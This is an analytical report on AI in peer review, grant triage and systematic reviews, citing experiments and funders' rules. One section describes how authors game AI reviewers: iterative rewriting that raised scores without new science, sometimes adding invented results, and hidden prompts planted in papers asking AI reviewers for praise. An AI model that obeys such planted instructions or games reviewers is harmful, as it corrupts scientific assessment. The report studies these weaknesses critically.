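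Suppose that a person catches a flaw 30% of the time and a model catches it 60% of the time, which is in the range of the better results on planted errors. Three people working independently catch it 66% of the time. If all three take their criticisms from the model, they catch it 60% of the time, so the model's higher rate roughly makes up for the lost independence. Two people working independently and one AI review together catch it 80% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4), assuming that the model and the people miss flaws independently. The 60% may be too high for the mistakes that scientists really make, but under the same assumption the mixed panel beats three people whenever the model catches more flaws than one person does.

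An official AI review fits this picture of two unaided people and one machine, because each paper gets one and the chair knows which it is. LLM-assisted reviews don't fit it, because no one controls how many of a paper's reviewers use a model. At ICLR 2027, MELD flagged both reviews in 40% of pairs and neither in only 15%. Many of those reviewers will have had a model polish their own points, but the typical panel there still doesn't match the picture. An official AI review would probably contribute fewer new criticisms to such a panel, since the other reviews would already include some of them.

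The ICML 2026 trial could show how much language models contribute to the convergence. The organisers could compare critique overlap on the papers they randomly moved to the ban with overlap on papers whose reviewers could use a model. Outsiders can't do this because the public records don't show which policy applied to each review. Even the organisers would probably underestimate the effect, because many reviewers ignored the ban.

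## Whether authors can game an AI reviewer

Gaming a reviewer means changing a paper to get a better verdict without improving the research. Authors have always written with reviewers in mind, but they usually don't know who will review their paper, and they wait weeks or months for a few reports. Anyone can run an AI reviewer, so an author can give a draft to the model that a reviewer or conference is likely to use, revise it in response to the criticisms, and ask again the same afternoon. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that each new review shows whether the last change raised the score. The author doesn't need to know which model the conference uses, because different models share some preferences. Nearly all the experiments on gaming AI reviewers use papers in machine learning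 and language processing.

### Higher scores without new results

Baumann and colleagues tested how much an author could gain from consulting an AI reviewer once. They had AI reviewers assess 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They then gave each paper and its review to a rewriting model, told it to revise the text for a higher score, and had the same reviewer score the result. No person checked the rewriting. They tried four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations.

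Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had also done the rewriting. If one of a paper's four reviews came from an AI reviewer, a gain of 0.45 in that review would raise the paper's average by 0.11. If all four reviewers took their scores from models, the average would rise by 0.45, which could decide a borderline case.

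Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average embedding similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues warn that if authors all write for the same AI reviewer, scientific writing will converge on the style it favours. Some convergence was inevitable in this experiment because two models from one company rewrote every paper from similar instructions. Papers would probably converge less if authors chose their own tools and edited the output.

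### Asking again and again

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a program rewrite more than 500 recent preprints, consulting the AI reviewer for up to eight rounds, without changing any data, figures, equations or numerical results. The average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point. On a subset of the papers, a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues gained only about 0.3 points, so most of the gain came from repeated revision aimed at the score. Scores levelled off at about 5 to 5.5 for papers that lacked important experiments, so the AI reviewers still gave some weight to the missing experiments.

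Some of the 1.21-point gain may be luck, because the program kept whichever version got the best reviews, and AI scores vary between runs even when the paper stays the same. But edits aimed at one model also raised scores from another, which luck would not explain.

Authors may be able to raise an AI reviewer's scores by rewording only the abstract. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that this raised scores by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and scores rose across disciplines.

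In July, Ananya (2026) brought the problem to a wider public in a Science News article, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The headline fits the results above, but two other studies found much smaller effects.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026, *Review Arcade*) had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B review and edit 984 language-processing papers for ten rounds. When the instructions allowed only superficial edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% went up and 28% went down, so the editing helped only a little. Instructions modelled on those of Baumann and colleagues helped less, with 31% up and 25% down. Hatzel and colleagues call that result non-significant, although it would pass the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.012). Even instructions that allowed the model to make up evidence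 had only a small effect, possibly because it mostly did not do so or because its changes made the papers inconsistent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested newer models on 120 ICLR 2026 papers. They had five models review the originals and rewritten versions, 4,200 manuscripts in all. The gain in score depended mostly on which model did the rewriting. A general rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's rewrites slightly lower than the originals. Getting feedback from an AI reviewer before a second rewrite worked no better than rewriting again without it.

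| | What changed | Reviewing models | Change in AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole text, one rewrite | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues | Presentation only, up to eight rounds | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | +1.21 |
| Gal | Abstract only | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.31, +0.88 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Superficial edits, ten rounds | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% up, 22% down |
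| Li and colleagues | Whole text, one rewrite | Five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.03 or +0.38, depending on the rewriting model |

Yang and colleagues may disagree with Li and colleagues about the value of feedback because the two groups used it differently. Li and colleagues gave the rewriting model a single review that it had written itself, and a different model scored the result in nine of their ten combinations of rewriter and reviewer. Yang and colleagues used the same model for the feedback in every round and for the final score. An author who knows which model a conference uses therefore probably has much more to gain than one who has to guess. The newest reviewers in any of these experiments were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and nobody has published a comparable test of GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

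### Whether the papers had become clearer

Some of the gain may be deserved, since reviewers assess clarity and a model can fix a confusing explanation. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but they argue that their rewriting catered to the reviewer's preferences rather than improving the substance.

They inspected the rewritten papers and found that the rewriting had added 78% more words expressing caution than it removed, and 45% more words of emphasis. In five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem without a proof. Hatzel and colleagues criticise the experiment because its instructions did not limit the model to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged larger ones. The 0.45 points could therefore come from some mix of clearer prose,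 more flattering prose and false content, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The scores on individual criteria suggest that clarity is not the main cause of the higher scores. If rewriting mostly made papers easier to read, the presentation score should change most. Li and colleagues found that the most influential wording changes affected the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. Gal also found higher scores for soundness and significance. This isn't conclusive, because a reader who understands a method better may rightly judge it sounder. But clarity can't explain one case that Yang and colleagues describe. An AI reviewer complained that a paper used only two datasets and gave it 3 out of 10. After the rewriting, the reviewer counted the same two datasets as a strength and gave the paper a 6.

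This can also hurt authors who never consult an AI reviewer, since one may give their papers lower scores for cautious wording. When Li and colleagues had models state papers' claims to novelty more cautiously, the scores fell by an average of 0.35 points.

### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding text addressed to AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding preprints that contained such text. Crouse (2025), in *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*, puts the number at 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary published the same month, lists 18. Most of the hidden text asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. One author planned to withdraw the paper.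 Another defended the text as a way to test whether reviewers were using AI, which many venues forbid.

That defence is weak for text that asks for praise, because a test only needs some harmless sign that a model has read the paper. Conferences now hide such phrases in papers to catch reviewers who use AI. One NeurIPS reviewer told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the phrases (*Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*).

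The 18 papers are a minimum, because authors could have removed such text before posting a preprint. According to Wang and colleagues, hidden instructions have raised ratings in several controlled studies, but some AI reviewers are much less affected than others. There is little evidence so far that any kind of manipulation has changed a real conference's decisions.

Venues have responded by banning such instructions. ICML 2026 rejects without review any paper that contains them, and AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics, treats them as misconduct. Agents4Science, a 2025 event where AI systems served as both authors and reviewers, screened its submissions for attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that a checker found such attempts in two papers, which the organisers did not accept.

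Screening can work here because there is something definite to find. It can't detect a paper that someone has merely reworded to please a model. Rewording also breaks no rule, since conferences generally let authors use AI for writing if they take responsibility for the content. Inventing results while rewriting a paper would still be misconduct.

### People are swayed too

Human reviewers also respond to things other than the science. King and Worthington list bias based on authors' characteristics, topics and methods as a known problem of human review. People preferred padded reviews in the NeurIPS experiment, so they may well reward length in papers too. Some authors have formed collusion rings to arrange favourable reviews for each other. An AI reviewer that doesn't see authors' names can't favour famous authors directly, though King and Worthington also cite concerns that models have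 learned to favour prestigious authors and institutions.

Baumann and colleagues reply that winning over one human reviewer does not help an author win over the next, whereas with models it can. This is partly right. Some habits do please most human reviewers, and researchers teach them to their students, but an author can't try eight drafts on a human reviewer and keep the best one, as they could with a model.

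Consulting an AI reviewer before submission can also improve the research. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, for instance, found a gap in a theoretical result for more than a third of the surveyed ICML 2026 authors. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that checked papers against the conference's checklist and found it helpful but possible to game.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that revises papers in response to AI reviews and can run new experiments as well as edit the text. Its papers improved much more with these reviews than when the system only followed the same self-review instructions each round. A second AI reviewer, not involved in the revisions, also scored the later versions higher, which the paper takes as a sign of real improvement. New experiments make that plausible, but the second reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues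 found that gains carried over between models even when the evidence stayed the same, so the models may prefer the same kinds of text. In a simulation called *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by models and 49% of those written by people.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare AI reviewers with human experts on the same pair of papers, the original and a reworded version with identical science. One group of experts would score the original and another the reworded version, without knowing which they had. If ΔA is the average change in the AI score and ΔH the change in the experts' score, on a common scale, then

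$$G = \Delta A - \Delta H$$

is the part of the gain that experts do not endorse. If the AI score rises by 0.45 and the experts' by 0.30, G is 0.15 and most of the gain reflects better writing, at least in the experts' eyes. None of the experiments above measured ΔH. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both versions.

The test would also need a control for chance. Li and colleagues found that low first scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, even when the rewriting was meant to make the paper less persuasive. Chance alone produces this pattern, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually do better the second time. Reviewing some unedited papers twice, as Hatzel and colleagues did, shows how much scores change by chance. The final scores should also come from fresh reviews, so that a draft's earlier lucky score doesn't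 count. Some of those reviews should come from a model that the author did not consult, to show how much a gain depends on knowing which model the conference uses.

A program that gave every paper the same score would resist rewording perfectly, and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to doing that in Guo's test. The test should therefore also change the science while keeping the writing the same, for instance by removing an experiment that a main claim depends on. Dycke and Gurevych tried changing the science in 2026 with 133 accepted AI and language-processing papers. Wang and colleagues report that edits that broke the support for a paper's claims did not change the AI reviewers' scores statistically significantly more than harmless edits did.

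Baumann and colleagues want conferences to run tests of this kind before they let an AI reviewer influence decisions. These tests would mainly require experts' time. If each assessment took about four hours, as in the Nature-family study, scoring both versions of 60 papers would take about 500 hours, roughly the total for that study.

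## Grant applications: AI scoring, AI triage and funders' rules

Grant applicants can reword a proposal to please a reviewer, as authors can reword a paper. A few funders have begun to use AI for triage, a first sorting that decides which applications get full human assessment. The evidence on grants comes from biomedical research and other sciences in the US, and from engineering, physical science and social science in the UK, so it covers fields that the machine-learning conferences do not. There is much less of it than there is from the conferences, because funders keep most proposals confidential.

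### Judging plans instead of results

Reviewers of a paper can check its numbers against its tables, but reviewers of a grant proposal have to estimate how likely the project is to succeed and how much success would be worth. Even the eventual results don't show whether the reviewers were right. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, give the example of a promising vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Reviewers agree with each other even less on proposals than on papers. Thelwall and colleagues cite an analysis of about 4,000 British social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers was only 0.2.

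Mistakes are also harder to find in grant review than in paper review. Researchers usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so Cortes and Lawrence could track what happened to the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. When a funder rejects a proposal, often nobody does the research. The funder can see which of its funded projects failed, but it rarely learns whether a project it rejected would have succeeded.

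Some good ideas never become competitive applications. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two researchers who want to study AI-driven news systems. One works on a language with few speakers and would need the first year to build a dataset. The other works on English and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose that way, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model trained on past awards would probably learn the same preference.

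### The rise in applications

Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 funders around the world, including the European Research Council and the medical charity Wellcome, received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The figures come from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. The share of applications below the quality threshold for further consideration fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

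James Wilsdon, who directs RoRI, and Geraint Rees of University College London published the figures in *Nature* and say it is not yet possible to tell how much of the change is due to AI. Some of it clearly has other causes. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, applications grew by more than 80% while the number of grants halved, over seven years that began well before ChatGPT, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Together, these changes would cut the success rate by about 72% (1 − 0.5/1.8), and researchers who fail more often have a reason to apply more often. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances and greater pressure on researchers to win grants.

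Rees and Wilsdon expect AI agents, which can carry out a task over many steps, to increase the numbers further. They predict that reviewers will face so many good proposals that their choices will be largely arbitrary. They propose judging the applicant and the research team more and the written proposal less, and having AI compare applicants' publications, collaborations and careers to draw up a shortlist. This would make a well-written proposal count for less, but it would also favour people who already have a record and would not help Trattner and LaRosa's first researcher.

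### Whether AI-assisted proposals are more conventional

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *PNAS*, 11 August 2026) provides the best evidence on applicants' use of language models. It covers every proposal that two large American universities submitted to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences, for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. There were about 4,100 NIH proposals and 1,600 NSF ones, including those that the agencies rejected. The study also uses the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards.

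They estimated LLM use with the word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues had applied to conference reviews. For human text, they used abstracts of grants that started in 2021. For AI text, they had GPT-3.5 reduce the same abstracts to bullet points and then write them out again in full. Estimates of α, the AI-written fraction of each later abstract, rose sharply from 2023 and split into two groups, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15%.

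To measure how unusual a proposal was, they used embeddings to calculate its abstract's average distance from every abstract that the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the proposals by that distance. They then fitted a regression:

$$y = \beta\,\alpha + \delta \log(\text{funding}) + \text{year} + \text{field} + \text{investigator}$$

Here *y* is the outcome, such as the distance ranking or whether the agency funded the proposal, and *β* is its association with LLM use. The investigator term makes the regression compare each scientist's proposals with one another, so a difference between scientists who like using models and those who don't can't produce the result.

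Abstracts with more LLM text were closer to what the agency had recently funded. Qian and colleagues compared abstracts a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the range of LLM use. Among awards, those with higher use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness at NSF and about 4 points lower at NIH, and proposals showed the same pattern. At NIH, proposals with higher use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, and awards with higher use led to about 5% more publications, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, LLM use was not significantly associated with funding or publications.

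The headline of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) goes further than this evidence supports. An embedding of an abstract reflects its wording as well as its idea, and language models tend to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, rewriting by a model also brought the embeddings of different papers closer together. A shift of 4 or 5 percentile points could come from rewording alone, or from scientists using models more for their routine proposals. Telling these explanations apart would require experts to compare the ideas without seeing the original wording.

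The difference between the agencies is also uncertain. The NSF set is less than half the size of the NIH set, so an effect of similar size could have gone undetected there. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward predictable projects that yield several papers, and that models help applicants propose such projects. That would be consistent with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that human reviewers disfavour highly novel proposals. To check whether the difference arose because the agencies fund different subjects, Qian and colleagues looked only at biomedical research, which both fund, and the difference remained, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026).

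The study covers only abstracts, so it misses scientists who used a model to come up with the idea or plan the experiments. Highly cited papers also take time to appear, and the study counted citations only up to November 2025 for grants that started in 2023 or 2024.

### How closely a model's scores match reviewers' scores

Thelwall and colleagues tested AI scoring on 2,267 applications to four open calls in 2023, two run by UKRI's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Outside reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6 in whole numbers. The applications with better scores had gone to a panel, whose members had scored them from 0 to 10 before meeting.

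UKRI allowed the researchers to see the applications only in a secure system cut off from the internet, so they could not use ChatGPT or Claude. Instead they ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The models received the funders' full assessment criteria, but only the vision and approach sections of each application. Gemma scored each application up to ten times with slightly reworded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results.

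All the models gave higher scores than people did and used less of the scale. In the first EPSRC call, for example, the largest Gemma model (27B) averaged 4.70 and the reviewers 4.37, and the model's averaged scores varied about a third as much as theirs. A cutoff designed for human scores would therefore let nearly everything through. Thelwall and colleagues looked only at how the models ranked the applications, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

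Gemma 3 27B did best. Its ranking correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panel's. The next table compares its agreement with individual people to their agreement with each other.

| Call | Applications | Model and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC, second | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
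| ESRC, first | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC, second | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model was only slightly worse than a typical outside reviewer, but far worse than a typical panellist. The second gap is probably exaggerated, because panellists read the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which tends to make them agree. The model had none of this information and only two of the six sections that the criteria referred to.

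It is tempting to compare the model's 0.26 with the 0.24 between two reviewers and conclude that it did better than a person. That comparison is unfair, as Thelwall and colleagues recognise, because the 0.26 is a correlation with an average, which is less noisy than one person's score. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, one reviewer should correlate with the average of *k* others at about

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

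With *r* at 0.24 and three other reviewers, an extra human reviewer would have scored about 0.34 on the test where the model scored 0.26.

Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.15 and 0.22. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so someone who used the model to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

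Earlier tests gave similar results. Gemma 3 27B reached a correlation of 0.24 on the full text of 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994, and 0.33 when it read only their titles and summaries. At one physics facility, the correlation between AI and expert scores for applications to use its equipment was between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

All the models in the UK test were small or medium-sized, and Gemma 3 27B was already well behind the best commercial models when the researchers chose it in late 2025. The smallest Gemma did much worse than the largest, so size seems to matter. On ICLR 2027 papers, Guo found that current models ranked submissions about as well as another human reviewer would. A current commercial model might do better than 0.26 on grants, but nobody has published that test on UKRI's applications. To run one, a funder would need a contract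 that keeps the proposals confidential.

Scores are a poor guide to the quality of a model's criticisms. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, applied the planted-error method to six EPSRC proposals, weakening them in areas such as the budget, the timeline and the team's competence. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the resulting comments could not replace human reviewers but gave them some useful suggestions. Six proposals are too few to conclude much more.

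### What a correlation of 0.26 means for triage

Thelwall and colleagues think scores like these are too weak for final decisions but might help identify the weakest applications for fast rejection. Whether that works depends mostly on how many applications the model rejects.

Suppose a call receives 1,000 applications and the funder can afford 90. This is realistic, since the ESRC funded only 9% of the standard grant applications in its 2023 round, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*. Call the 90 applications with the highest average reviewer scores the best ones. A model scores all 1,000, and the funder rejects those at the bottom of its ranking without showing them to anyone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's score *X* is related to the reviewers' average *Y* by

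$$X = \rho\,Y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

where both are on a standard scale, *Z* is random noise and *ρ* is about 0.27, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.26. The chance of losing one of the best applications is the chance that *X* falls below the cutoff when *Y* is in the top 9%. The table gives the expected number lost, along with the number for a lottery and for a single human reader whose ranking correlates with the average at 0.34.

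| Applications rejected at triage | Best 90 lost by lottery | Best 90 lost by the model | Best 90 lost by one human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 200 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 500 | 45 | 27 | 22 |

Rejecting the tenth of applications that the model ranks lowest saves a tenth of the reviewing and loses about 3 of the 90 best applications. Rejecting the bottom half saves half the reviewing but loses 27 of them. A single human reader rejecting half would lose 22, so most of the losses come from rejecting so many applications on one noisy judgement rather than from using a model.

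Some of the 27 would not be real losses, because the reviewers' average is itself a rough guide. By the same reasoning as above, the averages of two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at only about 0.5, close to the figure for the two NeurIPS committees in 2014. A second group would have chosen a different 90. But the same noise lowers the model's measured correlation with true quality, so the table doesn't show how many good projects the funder would lose.

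Triage also works best when some applications are obviously weak, and RoRI's figures suggest that fewer now are. If only 5% fall below the threshold for further consideration, rejecting the bottom fifth turns away many applications that reviewers would have taken seriously.

### Triage with and without people checking

The La Caixa Foundation in Spain uses AI trained on past applications to triage proposals in a competition for biomedical grants of up to €1 million. In one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two human reviewers checked the flagged applications and put 46 back into the competition. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 to specialists, who chose 34 for funding.

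The people who checked the flags overruled 38% of them, which suggests that they judged the applications for themselves. They may still have missed some mistakes, because reviewers who know that an algorithm has flagged an application may read it less generously. One could test the system by counting how many of the 46 rescued applications won a grant. At the same success rate as the rest, about two or three would have, so it would take many rounds to tell whether the flagged applications were weaker. The 76 rejections spared the specialists only about 11% of the applications.

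*AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, which is about the foundation's case, relays the warning that an algorithm trained on past decisions can match past reviewers closely because it has copied their biases. For example, if it has learned to favour readable prose, it may reject applicants who do not write in their first language.

A small UK funding call went much further. CRANE, a cybersecurity research network led by the University of Oxford, has £6 million from EPSRC (Greenberg, *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*). In June 2026 it invited its members to apply for about £580,000 in pilot grants of up to £50,000 each. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE (2026) expected to announce the results within six weeks, by 11 September.

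The call document stated, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". Under the call's rules, reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, and reviewers would be accountable for their reviews. The panel would identify applications that were not fundable and make the final ranking decisions. The document did not name any AI tool or give an accuracy figure for one.

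On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used an AI tool to reject half of the applications before any person had looked at them. Academics reacted with dismay. Ten days later, CRANE said it would reassess all the applications, including those the tool had not rejected, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

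The sentence about "initial assessment" warned applicants that CRANE might use AI, but someone reading the whole document would have expected people to decide which applications were unfundable. CRANE also had no human check like La Caixa's, and it rejected a far larger share. If its tool ranked applications about as well as Gemma 3 27B did, the example above suggests that it would have rejected nearly a third of the best ones. The tool may have been better or worse than that, and cybersecurity proposals of a few thousand words differ from full research grants.

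Thelwall and colleagues thought it might be acceptable for AI alone to decide on small grants, where expert time costs too much relative to the money, and CRANE's call is close to that case. Reviewing a £10,000 proposal properly could cost a noticeable fraction of the grant. The reaction suggests that academics will not accept such decisions merely because they are efficient, at least when nobody has told them plainly beforehand. Applicants had been told that experts would judge their work, and some had spent days writing up to 4,000 words.

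The reassessment could produce unusually good evidence, because funders almost never have people review applications that triage has rejected, and CRANE has promised to do that for its whole call. If it publishes how many of the applications the AI rejected win grants, other funders will have a measured error rate from a real competition. The comparison will be much less useful if reviewers know which applications the AI rejected.

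### What funders allow

Funders limit reviewers' use of AI for two reasons. A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a chatbot gives a confidential document to a company, and funders want the reviewer's judgement to be their own. A secure AI system solves only the confidentiality problem.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research at the frontier of every field, separates the two most clearly. The guidance in ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), dated 23 March, is built on confidentiality and on a principle of non-delegation, which forbids reviewers to hand the task of understanding or evaluating a proposal to an AI system. Reviewers may not:

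- upload any part of a proposal to an online tool such as ChatGPT, including its bibliography
- have a model summarise a proposal so that they needn't read it all, even a model on their own computer
- use a model to assess the methods or novelty
- have a model draft a review that they then edit
- ask a model whether their review has left out anything important

Reviewers may use a model to correct the grammar of a review, translate it, or search for information on the proposal's topic. They may also have it expand their own bullet points into paragraphs if the tool is secure and adds no new judgements. They may enter a proposal into a university's internal AI system if contracts protect the data, but they still may not delegate the review to it.

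The ERC lets reviewers use AI to expand their notes but not to draft reviews, a clear distinction that is hard to enforce. Gusev found that detectors flag both kinds of review, so the ERC could not use one to tell a permitted expansion from a forbidden draft. The ERC also forbids reviewers from asking a model what they have missed, because deciding what matters is part of their job. Reviewers who have already reached a judgement might benefit from asking, and this is one of the safer uses of AI in the evidence on reviewing papers.

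Several older rules are based on concerns about confidentiality. In June 2023 NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The same year, Australia's main funder of medical research, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), barred reviewers from entering any part of an application into an AI system. NSF told its reviewers in December 2023 not to upload proposals to AI tools that it has not approved. By contrast, ARPA-H, a US agency for ambitious health research, is piloting LLM tools in initial review.

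Rules for applicants are generally looser. NSF encourages them to disclose their use of generative AI but does not require it, and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality. NIH, which is stricter, said in July 2025 it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own work, though they may use AI for limited help. The same notice limited each principal investigator to six applications a year.

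The cap is probably the more effective of NIH's two rules, because the agency can count applications but can't reliably tell whether AI developed one. Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written applications "impossible to enforce". If the pattern in Qian and colleagues' study is causal, NIH's reviewers were rewarding the kind of writing the agency was trying to limit, although most of the study's proposals came before the notice.

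UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows the funder to respond to misconduct involving generative AI by rejecting an application, barring the person from applying again for any length of time, or ending existing funding. UKRI's newer plans are mostly about handling the volume of applications. On 10 September 2026, two weeks before the CRANE story broke, it announced eight measures that it would start to introduce from October. It wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. It will limit applications to some popular calls, interview applicants for higher-risk awards, and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals.

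Two of the measures concern triage. UKRI staff will test a first sorting of applications, in which they may reject some without outside review. UKRI will also explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial that compares an AI system's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's decisions. Staff triage is also being tested without affecting decisions, in UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment*, a partnership with RoRI. Staff score each application but don't reject any, so all of them still go to reviewers and UKRI can count how many good ones staff would have turned away.

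This is a much safer way to start than CRANE's, since no applicant loses a grant because of an untested tool. But UKRI can only compare the AI or the staff with its own past choices. A system that agreed with those choices perfectly would also repeat every mistake in them, and UKRI would still not know which rejected projects would have succeeded. To learn that, it could fund a small random sample of the applications that triage would reject and follow the projects for several years. Random selection would not be entirely new, since some funders already use a partial lottery to choose among applications that pass a first review.

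## Literature reviews and evidence summaries written with language models

AI is easier to test on systematic reviews than on grant review because systematic reviews cover finished studies, while grant proposals describe research that hasn't been done. Researchers can have a model redo a published systematic review and count the studies it misses. Nearly all of these tests are in medicine, and researchers often treat Cochrane's published reviews as the correct answer.

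After writing a protocol, the people doing a review work through five steps:

1. *Search*: query several databases and collect every record that might matter, often thousands.
2. *Screening*: discard the records that are clearly ineligible from their titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full and decide which to include.
3. *Data extraction*: copy out each study's methods, participants and results.
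4. *Risk of bias*: judge whether each study's design or conduct could have skewed its result.
5. *Synthesis*: combine the results, often in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average across studies.

### Search

Language models can write a query in a database's search language. But they can't yet run a search reliably enough on their own for a systematic review, according to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, an October 2026 survey of the research.

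A November 2026 test by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, had a better result. They entered the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews into Elicit, a commercial research tool, which returned on average 95.0% of the studies each review had included. The count covers only studies with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles, so it probably leaves out some of the older and more obscure studies that are hardest to find. Half of the researchers work for Elicit and half for the drug company Pfizer.

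### Studies lost at screening

When a person or model screens studies for a review, *sensitivity* is the share of eligible studies kept, and *specificity* is the share of ineligible ones discarded. The best-known system, otto-SR, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that its sensitivity was 96.7% on 32,357 records from five reviews, compared with 81.7% for people. Elicit reached 96.9% on abstracts from 108 Cochrane reviews. Older models that anyone can download did worse in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, which tried 515 prompts on versions of Llama and Mistral. For comparison, the 280 people in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* each screened abstracts alone, with a sensitivity of about 87%.

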